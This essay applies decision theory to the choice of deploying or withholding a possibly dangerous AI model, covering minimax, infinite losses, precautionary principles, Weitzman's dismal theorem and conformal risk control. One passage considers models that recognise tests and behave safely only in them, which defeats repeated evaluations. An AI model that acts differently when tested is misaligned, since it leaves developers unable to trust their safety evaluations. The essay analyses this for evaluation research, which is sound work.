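Assuming a constant loss from holding ignores states in which the withheld model would have prevented a disaster, for instance by helping to stop an attack. Suppose that in these states deploying causes no loss and holding causes a loss h, which is also unbounded.

The developer's worst case is finite only if it is certain never to deploy a dangerous model and never to hold back a needed one. It can't be certain of both, because either kind of model can have a clean run. If the developer ever deploys after a clean run, a high enough s makes its expected loss as large as we like. If it never does, a high enough h has the same effect. Every rule therefore has an infinite worst case, in both loss and regret, so minimax can't distinguish a developer that deploys after a million clean trials from one that deploys only if the model fails.

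Removing dominated rules doesn't break the tie. At any given harm rate, low severities favour deploying and high ones favour holding, as in the earlier example with an uncertain D. No rule does at least as well as another in every state, so every rule is admissible, even one that deploys after a bad evaluation result and holds after a good one.

A developer might try capping both losses, solving the problem and then raising the caps. Suppose there are only two states and the evaluation can't tell them apart. In one, deploying loses S and holding loses nothing, and in the other, deploying loses nothing and holding loses H. The minimax rule is to deploy with probability H/(S + H).

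| S, the loss from wrongly deploying | H, the loss from wrongly holding | Probability of deploying | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 500,000 |

As both ceilings rise, the worst-case loss grows without limit, and the probability of deploying depends on how fast the ceilings rise relative to each other. It can tend to 0, to 1 or to anything in between. Raising the ceilings gives a definite answer only if the developer can say how the two worst cases compare, and an unbounded loss function doesn't provide that comparison.

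### What the general theorems guarantee

Several theorems show that minimax rules exist under very general conditions, but the early ones assume a bounded loss, so they don't contradict these results. Wald made this assumption in his 1950 book, as did Miyasawa's *On the statistical decision function I* (1950), which used Wald's framework. For his closest match between admissible rules and Bayes rules, Wald added another assumption. Kudo's *Bayes Class and Wald Class* describes it as essentially requiring a compact set of states and a loss that varies smoothly with the state, uniformly across actions.

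An unbounded range of severities isn't compact, but Wald noted in 1949 that statisticians can often get around this in practice by restricting the unknown quantities to a bounded range. To do this, the developer would have to choose a maximum severity, and it doesn't have that number.

M. N. Ghosh extended Wald's theory, which had required bounded losses, to unbounded losses in 1952. According to Owhadi and Scovel, Lucien Le Cam also dropped the requirement that losses be finite in 1955. Le Cam required only *lower semicontinuity*, which means that as a sequence of actions approaches a limit, the loss may jump down at the limit but can't jump up.

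A condition of this kind prevents a different problem, in which every rule has a better one. In an exercise in *Decision Theory*, the action can be any positive number a, and the loss is 1/a. A larger a always gives a smaller loss, so every action is inadmissible. But the condition doesn't guarantee that the best rule's worst-case loss is finite.

When there are finitely many states, arbitrarily large losses don't by themselves break the minimax and complete class theorems. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, observes that most textbooks prove these theorems by assuming a lower bound on expected losses, and the proofs don't need an upper bound. Chaganty shows that even the lower bound is sometimes unnecessary. In one example with two states, a rule can gain any amount in one state by losing the same amount in the other. The lowest possible worst-case loss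 is 0, so a minimax rule exists. But if the states have prior probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, rules that gain more in the likelier state lower the average loss without limit, so there is no Bayes rule.

An infinite list of states can cause problems even when every loss is small. *Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) gives a standard example in which the statistician and nature each pick a number from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Whoever picks the smaller number wins 1 from the other. If the statistician commits first, even to a random choice, nature can pick a number small enough to win almost every time. If nature commits first, the statistician can do the same. The lowest worst-case loss is therefore 1, while the statistician can get as close as it likes to an average gain of 1 against any prior. In the one-test example these two values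 were equal, at 0.69.

*What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) removes nearly all the conditions by using a weaker definition of probability. Under the usual definition, the probability that some possibility on an infinite list of mutually exclusive ones is true equals the sum of their probabilities. *Finitely additive* probability requires this only for finite lists, so a prior can give probability 0 to every severity on an infinite list and still give probability 1 to the whole list.

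Such a prior can put all its weight on severities above any number the developer names. Schervish and colleagues prove that when these priors and randomized rules of the same kind are allowed, every decision problem whose losses are bounded below has a minimax rule and a least favourable prior. This holds for any set of states and any set of actions, even if some losses are infinite.

The theorem covers both of the developer's problems. When only deploying has an unbounded loss, the minimax rule is "always hold". When holding does too, every rule has an unbounded expected loss. The lowest worst case is then infinite, so every rule is minimax. Every rule is also a Bayes rule, because there is a prior under which every rule has an infinite average loss. In this second problem, the guarantee that a minimax rule exists does not help the developer choose a rule.

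Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, describe a 1978 theorem by Heath and Sudderth that used finitely additive priors but required a bounded loss. They consider this assumption very strong and remove it by letting priors use infinitely small probabilities. However, they cover only rules whose expected loss is finite in each state, which excludes any problem in which a single state has an infinite loss.

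### An infinite loss in a single state

A developer may instead assign an infinite loss to a single state, such as one in which deployment leads to human extinction. *Decision Theory* allows infinite losses and describes the corresponding outcomes as "ruin" or "death" for the decision maker and possibly for others.

We can see how such a loss affects admissibility in the earlier example with one test, which 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones pass. Deploying a dangerous model now has an infinite loss instead of a loss of 10.

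| Rule | Expected loss if safe | Expected loss if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Always deploy | 0 | Infinite |
| Deploy if passed | 0.1 | Infinite |
| Deploy if failed | 0.9 | Infinite |
| Always hold | 1 | 0 |

A dangerous model passes the test with probability 0.2, so "deploy if passed" has infinite expected loss in the dangerous state, just as "always deploy" does. It does worse than "always deploy" in the safe state because the developer sometimes holds back a safe model. "Always deploy" therefore dominates it, as well as every random mixture of rules that includes some chance of deployment. The only admissible rules are "always deploy" and "always hold", which both ignore the test.

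A better test wouldn't change this. Even if only one dangerous model in a billion passed, the expected loss in the dangerous state would still be infinite. The expected loss is finite only if a dangerous model can never pass. In that case the infinite loss has probability zero, and Schervish and colleagues, like most mathematicians, count infinity times zero as zero.

Respect for dominance is normally the least controversial part of the theory, but here it would lead a developer that fears extinction above everything else to skip its safety tests. This happens because the rules are compared by expected loss. If extinction is an infinite loss, a 20% chance of it has the same expected loss as certain extinction, even though the first is much less likely. A developer that has accepted any chance of extinction can therefore raise that chance without increasing its expected loss. With a finite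 loss of a trillion, "deploy if passed" would have an expected loss of 200 billion in the dangerous state, a fifth of the expected loss of "always deploy".

"Always deploy" no longer dominates under Manski and Tetenov's proposal to compare whole distributions of losses, because it leads to an infinite loss for all dangerous models, while "deploy if passed" leads to one for 20% of them.

Careful testing can remain admissible if there are other dangerous states with finite losses, but only because of those states. Suppose the model may be safe, moderately dangerous (with a loss of 10 if deployed) or catastrophic (with an infinite loss if deployed), and that 20% of models of either dangerous kind pass the test. "Deploy if passed" is then admissible because it has a lower expected loss than "always deploy" when the model is moderately dangerous. But every rule that allows deployment has the same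 infinite expected loss in the catastrophic state, so that state doesn't affect a developer's choice among them.

Infinite losses don't always cause this problem. Schervish and colleagues mention a way of scoring forecasts that gives a forecaster an infinite loss if something happens after they gave it a probability of zero. The forecaster can avoid this loss and still make useful forecasts by never giving a probability of exactly zero, whereas the developer can avoid its infinite loss only by never deploying.

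### When testing can keep the worst case finite

Unbounded losses have these effects in the running example because the evaluation is no better at catching severe dangers than mild ones. Suppose instead that it catches severe dangers more often. For simplicity, suppose also that deploying a dangerous model causes a loss equal to its severity s, and that holding causes a loss of 1. If m(s) is the probability that a model of severity s passes the whole evaluation, the expected loss from deploying such a model by mistake is s × m(s). This is bounded only if m(s) falls at least as fast as s rises, so that a danger a thousand times as severe is roughly at least a thousand times less likely to pass.

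A trial can fall well short of this standard and still be useful, because the miss probabilities of independent trials multiply. Suppose one trial misses a danger of severity s with probability s^(−0.1). Ten independent trials all miss it with probability s^(−1), so the expected loss from missing it is s × s^(−1) = 1 at every severity.

| Severity | One trial misses | Expected loss after 5 trials | After 9 trials | After 10 trials |
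|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 32% | 316 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 1 |

With nine trials the expected loss is unbounded, although it grows slowly. With ten, the rule's total expected loss stays below 2, including the loss from holding models that fail.

Even when testing has a finite worst case, "always hold" remains the minimax rule because its worst case is still 1. But minimax regret can again favour testing. With 20 trials, the highest regret from deploying dangerous models is only 0.25, and the developer should test if safe models pass often enough. If holding also has an unbounded loss, then as h rises, the probability of wrongly holding a needed model must fall in the same way.

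More generally, if one trial misses a danger of severity s with probability s^(−a), the developer needs at least 1/a trials to keep the expected loss bounded. Some tests never achieve this, however often the developer repeats them. If a trial misses with probability 1/ln(s), which falls extremely slowly as s grows, the expected loss after n trials is s/(ln s)^n, which grows without limit for any fixed n. If a trial misses one danger in ten at every severity, ten trials miss one in ten billion, and the expected loss is s divided by ten billion, which still has no ceiling.

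### Are worse dangers easier to detect?

To cause very great harm, a model usually needs unusual abilities, and developers are fairly good at noticing these. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI recognised that the model might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. If a model must complete twenty difficult steps to cause a disaster, its developer can test for the ability to do each one. If the model reliably fails at any of them, the developer can rule out that route to disaster, however severe the outcome would have been.

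This argument works best for models that lack a dangerous ability. If a model has the ability, the developer must find out whether it would use that ability to cause harm or help someone else do so. A safe model and a dangerous one may then get the same score, and a developer that withholds both avoids the danger but also loses the use of the safe model.

Worse behaviour may also be rarer. Suppose the harm rate p is 1 divided by the square root of the severity s. At a severity of a million, p is 0.001, the expected loss from deploying is 1,000, and 59% of such models pass 520 trials. At a severity of 10 billion, p is 0.00001, the expected loss is 100,000, and 99.5% pass. As severity rises, the expected loss grows and the evaluation becomes less likely to detect the danger. The expected loss, s × p, stays bounded only if p falls at least as fast as 1/s.

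The calculation with ten trials assumed that each trial gives the developer a fresh chance to notice the danger, which fails if a model recognises tests and behaves safely in them. Suppose one dangerous model in a thousand, at every severity, does this in all tests. Then at least one in a thousand dangerous models passes however many trials the developer runs, and the expected loss is at least s/1,000. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, the share that pass could rise with severity.

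The condition therefore seems plausible for dangers that depend on a visible ability, but doubtful for those a model could conceal. It has to hold for every kind of danger, because one exception makes the worst case infinite. A developer cannot confirm it by experiment, because any set of experiments covers a limited range of severities and the condition concerns arbitrarily large ones.

### Precaution as a worst-case rule

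Philosophers and lawyers have had a similar argument about the *precautionary principle* from environmental policy. Its strong form requires people to take measures against a serious harm they can't rule out. Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, begins from the complaint that the principle has no commonly accepted definition and no criteria for applying it. He proposes reading it as *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under certain conditions.

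Gardiner takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: the decision makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against everything they can imagine.

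These conditions fit the case in which only deploying has an unbounded loss. The developer has evidence about p but no probabilities for s, holding guarantees a loss of no more than 1, and deploying could have an intolerable outcome. It is more debatable whether the developer cares little about the benefits of deployment, which might include medical treatments. If holding also has an unbounded loss, minimax gives no guidance, and Gardiner's principle doesn't apply either because no option guarantees an acceptable minimum.

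Gardiner believes that his principle matches people's intuitions about central cases, including environmental ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that several precautionary practices drawn from navigation match those intuitions better. On this view, the practices are too different to rank from weak to strong, so there is no moderate version for Gardiner to identify.

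The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more damaging objection to the strong form of the principle. Every option carries some risk of serious harm, including regulation and doing nothing, so a principle that prohibits such risks prohibits every option. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. A developer that considers a disaster its model might cause, but not one it might prevent, will think precaution clearly favours holding the model back, and another developer could make the opposite mistake and conclude that precaution favours deployment.

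Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle also applies to minimax when both options have unbounded losses. The principle forbids every option, while minimax permits them all because they tie, so neither gives the developer a reason to choose one over another. Sunstein still accepts a narrower principle against catastrophe for situations in which people can't assign probabilities.

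The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a precaution must be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the standard of harm and evidence used to justify a precaution must not also count against taking it. Efficiency means choosing, among the precautions that pass this test, the one with the smallest downsides. A developer that withholds a model because deploying it could conceivably cause a disaster fails the consistency requirement, because withholding it could conceivably cause one too. The developer could instead require a scientifically plausible account of how the disaster would happen. If there is such an account for deployment but not for withholding, then withholding the model is justified, unless a restricted release would prevent the same harm with smaller downsides.

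Steel's test is a good answer to the charge that precaution forbids everything, because it requires the developer to judge both kinds of disaster by the same standard. In Wald's terms, the developer removes the states that lack enough evidence, and if that removes every state in which holding is disastrous, the tie disappears. But the choice then depends mostly on the standard of evidence, and people who disagree about deployment will probably disagree about the standard. If both disasters are plausible, Steel's test can't justify either choice.

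Minimax also gives evaluations no role when only deployment has an unbounded loss. After 520 trials without harm, a developer might rule out harm rates above 0.57%. But a rate of 0.5% would remain plausible, and if the severity s has no upper bound, the loss at that rate is still unbounded.

A developer could instead give the worst case extra attention without ignoring other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes two reasons for doing so: aversion to uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and *risk-avoidance*, the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known. The paper argues that risk-avoidance gives the precautionary principle a better foundation, and that either view can be modified to give the worst case extra, but not exclusive, attention.

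Suppose the developer scores each rule by adding 99% of its average loss under some prior to 1% of its worst-case loss. If only deploying has an unbounded loss, every rule that allows deployment scores infinity, because 1% of infinity is infinity. The developer could instead give worse outcomes more weight within the average. This weighted average can be finite even when losses are unbounded, but not always.

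## Why the average loss may be infinite or impossible to estimate

An average weights each outcome by its probability, so it can be finite even when the worst-case loss is infinite. A developer could estimate the average loss from trials, or put a prior on the severity s and calculate the average from that. Both methods can fail when losses are unbounded.

### Losses that trials almost never show

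Suppose the developer can score each trial by the loss the same behaviour would have caused in real use. The developer should deploy if the mean loss is below 1, the loss from holding. After n trials without any loss, the sample mean is 0, which seems to favour deploying.

But the model may have a flaw that appears in each trial with probability 1/(100n) and causes a loss of 100nv. The model's mean loss is then v. The flaw appears in none of the n trials with probability (1 − 1/(100n))^n, which is about e^(−0.01), or 99%. This probability does not depend on v, so the mean loss could be 2 or 2 trillion. The table shows flaws that give a mean loss of 1,000.

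| Trials | Chance of the flaw in each trial | Loss when it appears | Chance that every trial misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 52,000 | 52 million | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 100 billion | 99% |

A longer evaluation would probably catch the flaw in the first row, but it would miss a rarer, more harmful one. The rule of three still holds, but it bounds only the frequency of losses, and the mean also depends on their size.

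Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no statistical method can overcome this problem. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists the theorem's three conditions on the set of possible distributions: each distribution has a finite mean, every number is the mean of at least one of them, and any mixture of two distributions in the set also belongs to it. If a method of calculating a 95% confidence interval for the mean is reliable for every distribution in the set, then whatever the true distribution is, the interval must contain any given number, however large, at least 95% of the time, which makes it useless.

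*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a short proof, which this example illustrates. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials on a model whose mean loss is 0.5. A second model is identical except that one use in 100 million causes a loss of 100 trillion, which raises its mean loss to about 1 million. The flaw would appear in only about one in 10,000 evaluations of this size. A valid 95% confidence interval for the mean loss must contain 1 million at least 95% of the time for the second model, so it must contain 1 million at least 94.99% of the time for the first. Making the flaw rarer and its loss larger brings this figure as close to 95% as we like, and the same argument works for any number in place of 1 million.

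Because losses cannot fall below zero, a test can show that the mean loss is too high. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, study tests of whether the mean of a non-negative quantity is above 1, the break-even point in the running example. Suppose one trial in 100 causes a loss of 10,000 and the other 99 cause none. Under one test that they prove valid, the p-value is about 0.027, so the developer can reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that the mean loss is at most 1, which can justify holding the model back. Without further assumptions, no valid test can establish that the mean is below 1, so an evaluation can never justify deployment.

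### What an assumption about the tail provides

The usual textbook interval is the sample mean plus or minus about two standard errors. After a run without losses, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0 even if large losses are possible. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many programs for testing simulated systems use unsound intervals, often of this general type. They solve this by bounding the range of outcomes using knowledge of the system, such as the number of steps and the most that any one step can contribute. A developer can often find those limits in a simulator's code, but has no such code for the world in which people will use a model.

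A weaker assumption limits the average of the squared loss instead of the loss itself. *Can we have it all?* (2025) uses moment restrictions like this one to avoid Bahadur and Savage's result. If the squared loss averages at most M², the mean loss is at most M times the square root of the probability that any loss occurs. The rule of three limits that probability to about 3/n after n trials without a loss. If M is 1,000, then 10,000 such trials show that the mean loss is at most about 17, and the developer would need 3 million to lower that bound to 1. However, the trials cannot confirm the value of M, because a rare flaw that raises the mean loss raises the mean squared loss even more.

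### The largest possible loss in conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing how cautiously to use a machine-learning model. It works for any distribution of losses below a known ceiling, and its formula shows how the ceiling affects that choice. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the user can adjust a setting and that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. For the developer, this setting could be the strictness of a filter. The strictest filter would block every request, which amounts to withholding the model.

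The developer wants the expected loss from the next use to be at most α. It chooses the least strict setting that satisfies:

[n/(n + 1)] × (average loss in the n trials) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here B is the largest possible loss. The method treats the next use as another case like the trials. Since the loss in that case is not yet known, the formula sets it to B.

After a clean run the condition becomes B/(n + 1) ≤ α. If α is 1, the loss from holding, the developer needs 999 clean trials to deploy when B is 1,000 and 999,999 when B is 1 million. With only 10,000 trials, B can be at most 10,001. If B has no limit, no number of trials satisfies the condition, so the method defaults to the strictest setting and the developer holds whatever the results, as under minimax.

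Later versions of the method still depend on B. A stricter filter can increase the loss, for instance by blocking people who are trying to stop an attack. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers such cases, but its guarantee allows the expected loss to exceed the target by an amount proportional to B. With 100 possible settings and 10,000 trials, this amount is about 1.8% of B. If B is 1,000, that is about 18, whereas B/(n + 1) is about 0.1.

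*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach to decide how far a new AI system may depart from the behaviour of an older one known to be safe. The method limits how much more likely the new system can be than the old one to take any given action, and sets that limit using data from the old system. Its guarantee also requires bounded losses. In the paper's main illustration, each broken safety constraint counts as a loss of 1. A developer that counted failures this way would have bounded losses, but only because it treated a minor failure and a catastrophe as equally bad.

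### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A developer can use a prior on severity as well as trials to estimate the mean loss, but the mean under that prior may be infinite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that an infinite mean is hard to avoid when people have limited data about catastrophes. His argument is known as the *dismal theorem*.

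Weitzman models the value of one extra unit of consumption in a future that climate change may have made very poor. This value, which economists call *marginal utility*, grows without limit in the model as consumption falls towards zero.

1. Set present consumption at 1 and let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, so that a very negative Y is a catastrophe. The value of an extra unit of consumption is then e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk.
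2. If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, the probability of a catastrophe falls faster than e^(−ηY) rises as the catastrophe gets worse. The average of e^(−ηY) is finite.
3. In practice nobody knows the spread. People estimate it from a prior and n past observations, and have to average over all the spreads that remain possible. This turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls only as a power of their distance from the centre. Such a distribution has a *fat tail*.
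4. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the average of e^(−ηY) is now infinite.

The table shows the probability density at several values of Y, multiplied by the value of an extra unit at each, with η = 2. The bell curve has a spread of 1, and the Student t distribution has ten degrees of freedom, roughly what ten observations would give.

| Distance of Y below its centre | Contribution with a known spread | Contribution with an estimated spread |
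|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| 10 | under 0.0001 | 353 |
| 20 | under 0.0001 | 120 million |

More observations make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of them. A prior that gives less weight to large spreads also thins the tail without making the average finite. The developer would face this problem if the loss rose exponentially with some quantity, such as how long a harmful program keeps copying itself, and the developer had to estimate that quantity's variability from a few past cases.

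### Which assumptions make the average infinite

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the mathematics but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he traced the result to two assumptions: marginal utility must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption must fall slowly enough.

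A fat tail alone does not make an average infinite. Suppose that at low levels of consumption c, the probability density is proportional to c^k and marginal utility is c^(−α). The average marginal utility is finite if α is below k + 1 and infinite otherwise. With k = 1.5, it is finite for α = 2 and infinite for α = 3.

Weitzman also put the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which is a much stronger assumption than putting it on consumption itself. In the example with k = 1.5, consumption is about 3 trillion times less likely to fall below a ten-billionth of its present level than below a hundred-thousandth. With the Student t distribution from the table centred on present consumption, that factor is only about 800.

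Nordhaus used the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to estimate how fat real tails are. Falls in output followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, or about 2.4 for the most severe falls. Taking 3 as a typical exponent, Nordhaus calculated that risk aversion (α) would have to be at least 4 for the average to be infinite, which is higher than economists normally observe.

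This evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimated exponents describe the cumulative distribution, so the average becomes infinite once α reaches the exponent. The threshold is therefore 3 instead of 4, and only about 2.4 if the most severe falls are the better guide. The most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia. National slumps are also weak evidence about a worldwide collapse, in which no other country could send help. Bahadur and Savage's theorem applies here too, because the average depends on events worse than any in the records.

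Nordhaus also objected that the theorem does not compare policies, and this objection matters more to the developer. If nothing can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, they should not affect the choice between ways of preparing for smaller ones, even if they make the average loss infinite. Similarly, suppose a rival's model may cause an unbounded loss whether or not the developer deploys its own. Deploying and not deploying may then both have an infinite average loss. Regret leaves out the shared loss, so average regret can still be finite and lower for one action. This helps only if the developer's own model adds no unbounded danger.

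In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck objected mainly to unbounded marginal utility. If marginal utility is bounded, the average loss is finite however fat the tail is, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one. Antony Millner reviewed the dispute in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) and found that the objections about policy and about fat tails succeed against Weitzman's original model but not against extended versions of it. The objection to the utility function survived his review, although it leaves open how bad society should consider a catastrophe to be.

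Weitzman (2011) replied that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular model. This is reasonable, because the critics showed that the average loss need not be infinite but did not show that anyone can learn the shape of the tail from data. Nordhaus also warned that other dangers, from asteroids to "robotic enslavement", could still have tails that dominate the decision.

### Averaging over severity in the running example

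Nordhaus proposed checking whether a decision stops changing as one includes rarer and rarer events. To apply this check to the running example, suppose the developer knows that the harm rate p is 0.01 and assigns a prior probability of x^(−a) to a severity above x, for every x above 1. A smaller a means a fatter tail. The table gives the average loss from deploying when the developer counts every severity above a ceiling as equal to the ceiling.

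| Ceiling on severity | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 1 million | 0.02 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.22 | 632 |
| None | 0.02 | Infinite | Infinite |

With a = 2, the average loss settles at 0.02, so the developer should deploy even though the loss has no upper limit. Minimax would have it hold, so averaging avoids the failure of worst-case comparison if the tail is thin enough. With a = 0.5, the developer should deploy if the ceiling is 1,000 and hold if it is 1 million.

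When a = 1, the average loss is infinite, so the developer should hold. But this average exceeds 1, the loss from holding, only if the developer counts severities above about 10^43. Few people would want their decision to depend on whether losses of that size are possible.

More clean trials would lower the developer's estimate of p, which can change the decision when a is above 1. When a is 1 or less, the average stays infinite for any positive p, so no number of clean trials would justify deployment. The developer's choice therefore depends on the exponent a, and the trials provide no evidence about it.

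### Why Savage's axioms require bounded losses

Infinite averages may be a sign that an unbounded loss function is a mistake. Savage justified averaging by deriving it from axioms about preferences. Anyone whose choices satisfy the axioms acts as if they had a prior and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which can be read as negative loss. In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that the axioms also imply that utility is bounded, and Savage acknowledged this in the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics*.

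Two of the axioms are enough to show why. The *sure-thing principle* implies that improving one possible result of a gamble, without changing the others, makes the gamble better. Savage's last axiom implies that if one gamble is no better than any outcome a second gamble could produce, it is no better than the second gamble.

Suppose the St Petersburg game has losses of 2, 4, 8 and so on in place of prizes. Its average loss is infinite, so it is worse than any certain loss. If the first result instead causes no loss, the changed game is better than the original by the sure-thing principle. But its average loss is still infinite, so each game is worse than every outcome of the other. By the last axiom, each game is then at least as bad as the other, so they are equally bad, which contradicts the changed game being better. With a ceiling on losses, the contradiction disappears because no gamble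 can be worse than every possible loss.

### What goes wrong without a bound

Recent results show that the difficulty remains even without Savage's last axiom, which is more technical than the others. In *Impossibility Results for Unbounded Utilities* (2022), Paul Christiano instead used the simpler principle that replacing every possible result of a gamble with something worse makes the gamble worse, even if it has infinitely many results.

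Suppose a developer faces possible losses of 3, 9, 27 and so on, and would rather take any one of these losses for certain than an even chance of losing nothing or the next larger amount. A gamble causes a loss of 3 with probability 1/2, 9 with probability 1/4, 27 with probability 1/8, and so on. If we replace each loss with an even chance of nothing or the next loss, the new gamble should be worse, because we have replaced every outcome with one the developer considers worse. But the new gamble causes no loss with probability 1/2, a loss of 9 with probability 1/4, a loss of 27 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the original gamble with the loss of 3 replaced by no loss, so it should also be better.

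*Infinite Prospects* (Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, 2021) studies an extension of the sure-thing principle to infinitely many cases. Unbounded losses can break this principle. Suppose two models, A and B, will each cause a loss set by its own St Petersburg game, so that each has an infinite expected loss. If the developer learned A's loss, that loss would be finite, so the developer would prefer A to B even with a penalty of 1,000 added to A. This holds for every possible value of A's loss, so by the extended principle the developer should prefer A with the penalty before learning anything. The same reasoning favours B with a penalty over A, and the two preferences are inconsistent. The paper shows that people who violate the principle may choose dominated strategies, pay to avoid information and reject expert advice.

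A bounded loss function has its own problems. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) argues that every theory must be reckless, timid or inconsistent in how it ranks options. The argument mostly concerns gains, but a version for losses starts with a certain loss of 1, then takes 2,000 steps that each make the loss ten times as large and 1% less likely. If each step makes things worse, a roughly one in 500 million chance of the enormous final loss is worse than a certain loss of 1.

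In a sequence of risks where each step lowers the probability of a loss by 1% but vastly increases its size, a person who accepts that every step makes the risk worse is reckless, and would make any sacrifice to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently large loss. As an extreme example, Nordhaus points out that Weitzman's model treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, so it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a deadly asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). A person who rejects some step is timid, because they let a 1% fall in probability outweigh even a vast increase in the loss. Any bounded loss function leads to such a step. The remaining option is to accept every step but deny that the last risk is worse than the first, which makes the ranking inconsistent.

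### Keeping unbounded losses

Some theorists have a moral reason to keep unbounded utility and weaken an axiom instead. If a catastrophe that kills twice as many people is always twice as bad, losses cannot level off as the number of deaths grows. A bounded loss function must eventually give additional deaths almost no weight.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility allow unbounded losses as long as each gamble has finitely many outcomes. The contradictions above all involve gambles with infinitely many outcomes. In 1993, Peter Wakker extended the theory by replacing the conditions that force utility to be bounded with one that relates each gamble to versions of it with the extreme outcomes cut off. The extended theory permits unbounded utility and covers gambles with finite averages, such as deploying with a = 2 in the table above.

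In 2009, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that someone with unbounded utilities who respects certain basic principles cannot always be indifferent between two gambles that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. A supporter of unbounded utility can accept this, but then the probabilities and losses no longer determine the choice. Other responses are to say that some gambles cannot be compared, or to ignore very small probabilities.

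Restricting the theory to gambles with finite averages is the least disruptive of these changes, because it keeps the ordinary calculation wherever that calculation gives an answer. In the hardest case, though, deploying and holding could each lead to a catastrophe, and the prior on severity has a tail exponent of 1 or less for both. Neither action then has a finite average loss, so the restricted theory does not rank them.

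## Bounding the loss, the states or the priors

A developer can make the criteria usable again by limiting how large a loss can be, which states it guards against, or which priors it considers. Someone has to choose each limit, so it matters how sensitive the decision is to that choice.

### Is extinction a finite loss?

One way to bound the loss is to put a dollar value on the lives of everyone who could die. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more when they set safety policies. At $10 million each, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If holding a model costs society $1 billion, the largest possible loss, M, is 80 million times the loss from holding. M is enormous but finite, so the theorems for bounded losses apply.

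Extinction would also prevent all later lives, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill stress could number in the trillions. Counting one trillion of them at the same price per life raises M to about 10 billion, which is still finite. The loss becomes unbounded only if the developer can't cap the number of future people or the weight they receive.

Economists usually cap that weight by discounting. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values an endless future with a constant population at one year's welfare divided by the discount rate. That future is worth 100 years of welfare at a rate of 1% a year and 10,000 years at 0.01%, and its value has no limit at zero. A developer that sees no reason to value later lives less would reject this cap, but could still discount for the chance that something else ends humanity first. If that chance were a steady 0.1% a year, the expected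 future would last about 1,000 years.

In the climate debate, Pindyck's objection to the dismal theorem was in effect a proposal to cap marginal utility. One way to do this is to assume that consumption can't fall below some floor. The table shows the effect of several floors in the earlier example of Weitzman's model, with η = 2 and a Student t distribution centred on present consumption.

| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Highest value of an extra unit | Average value of an extra unit |
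|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 22,000 | 26 |
| 0.005% | 485 million | 800 |
| 0.0000002% | 235 quadrillion | 340 million |

Each floor gives a finite average, but the averages differ by a factor of more than ten million. People who agree about the climate could therefore recommend very different policies if they chose different floors.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

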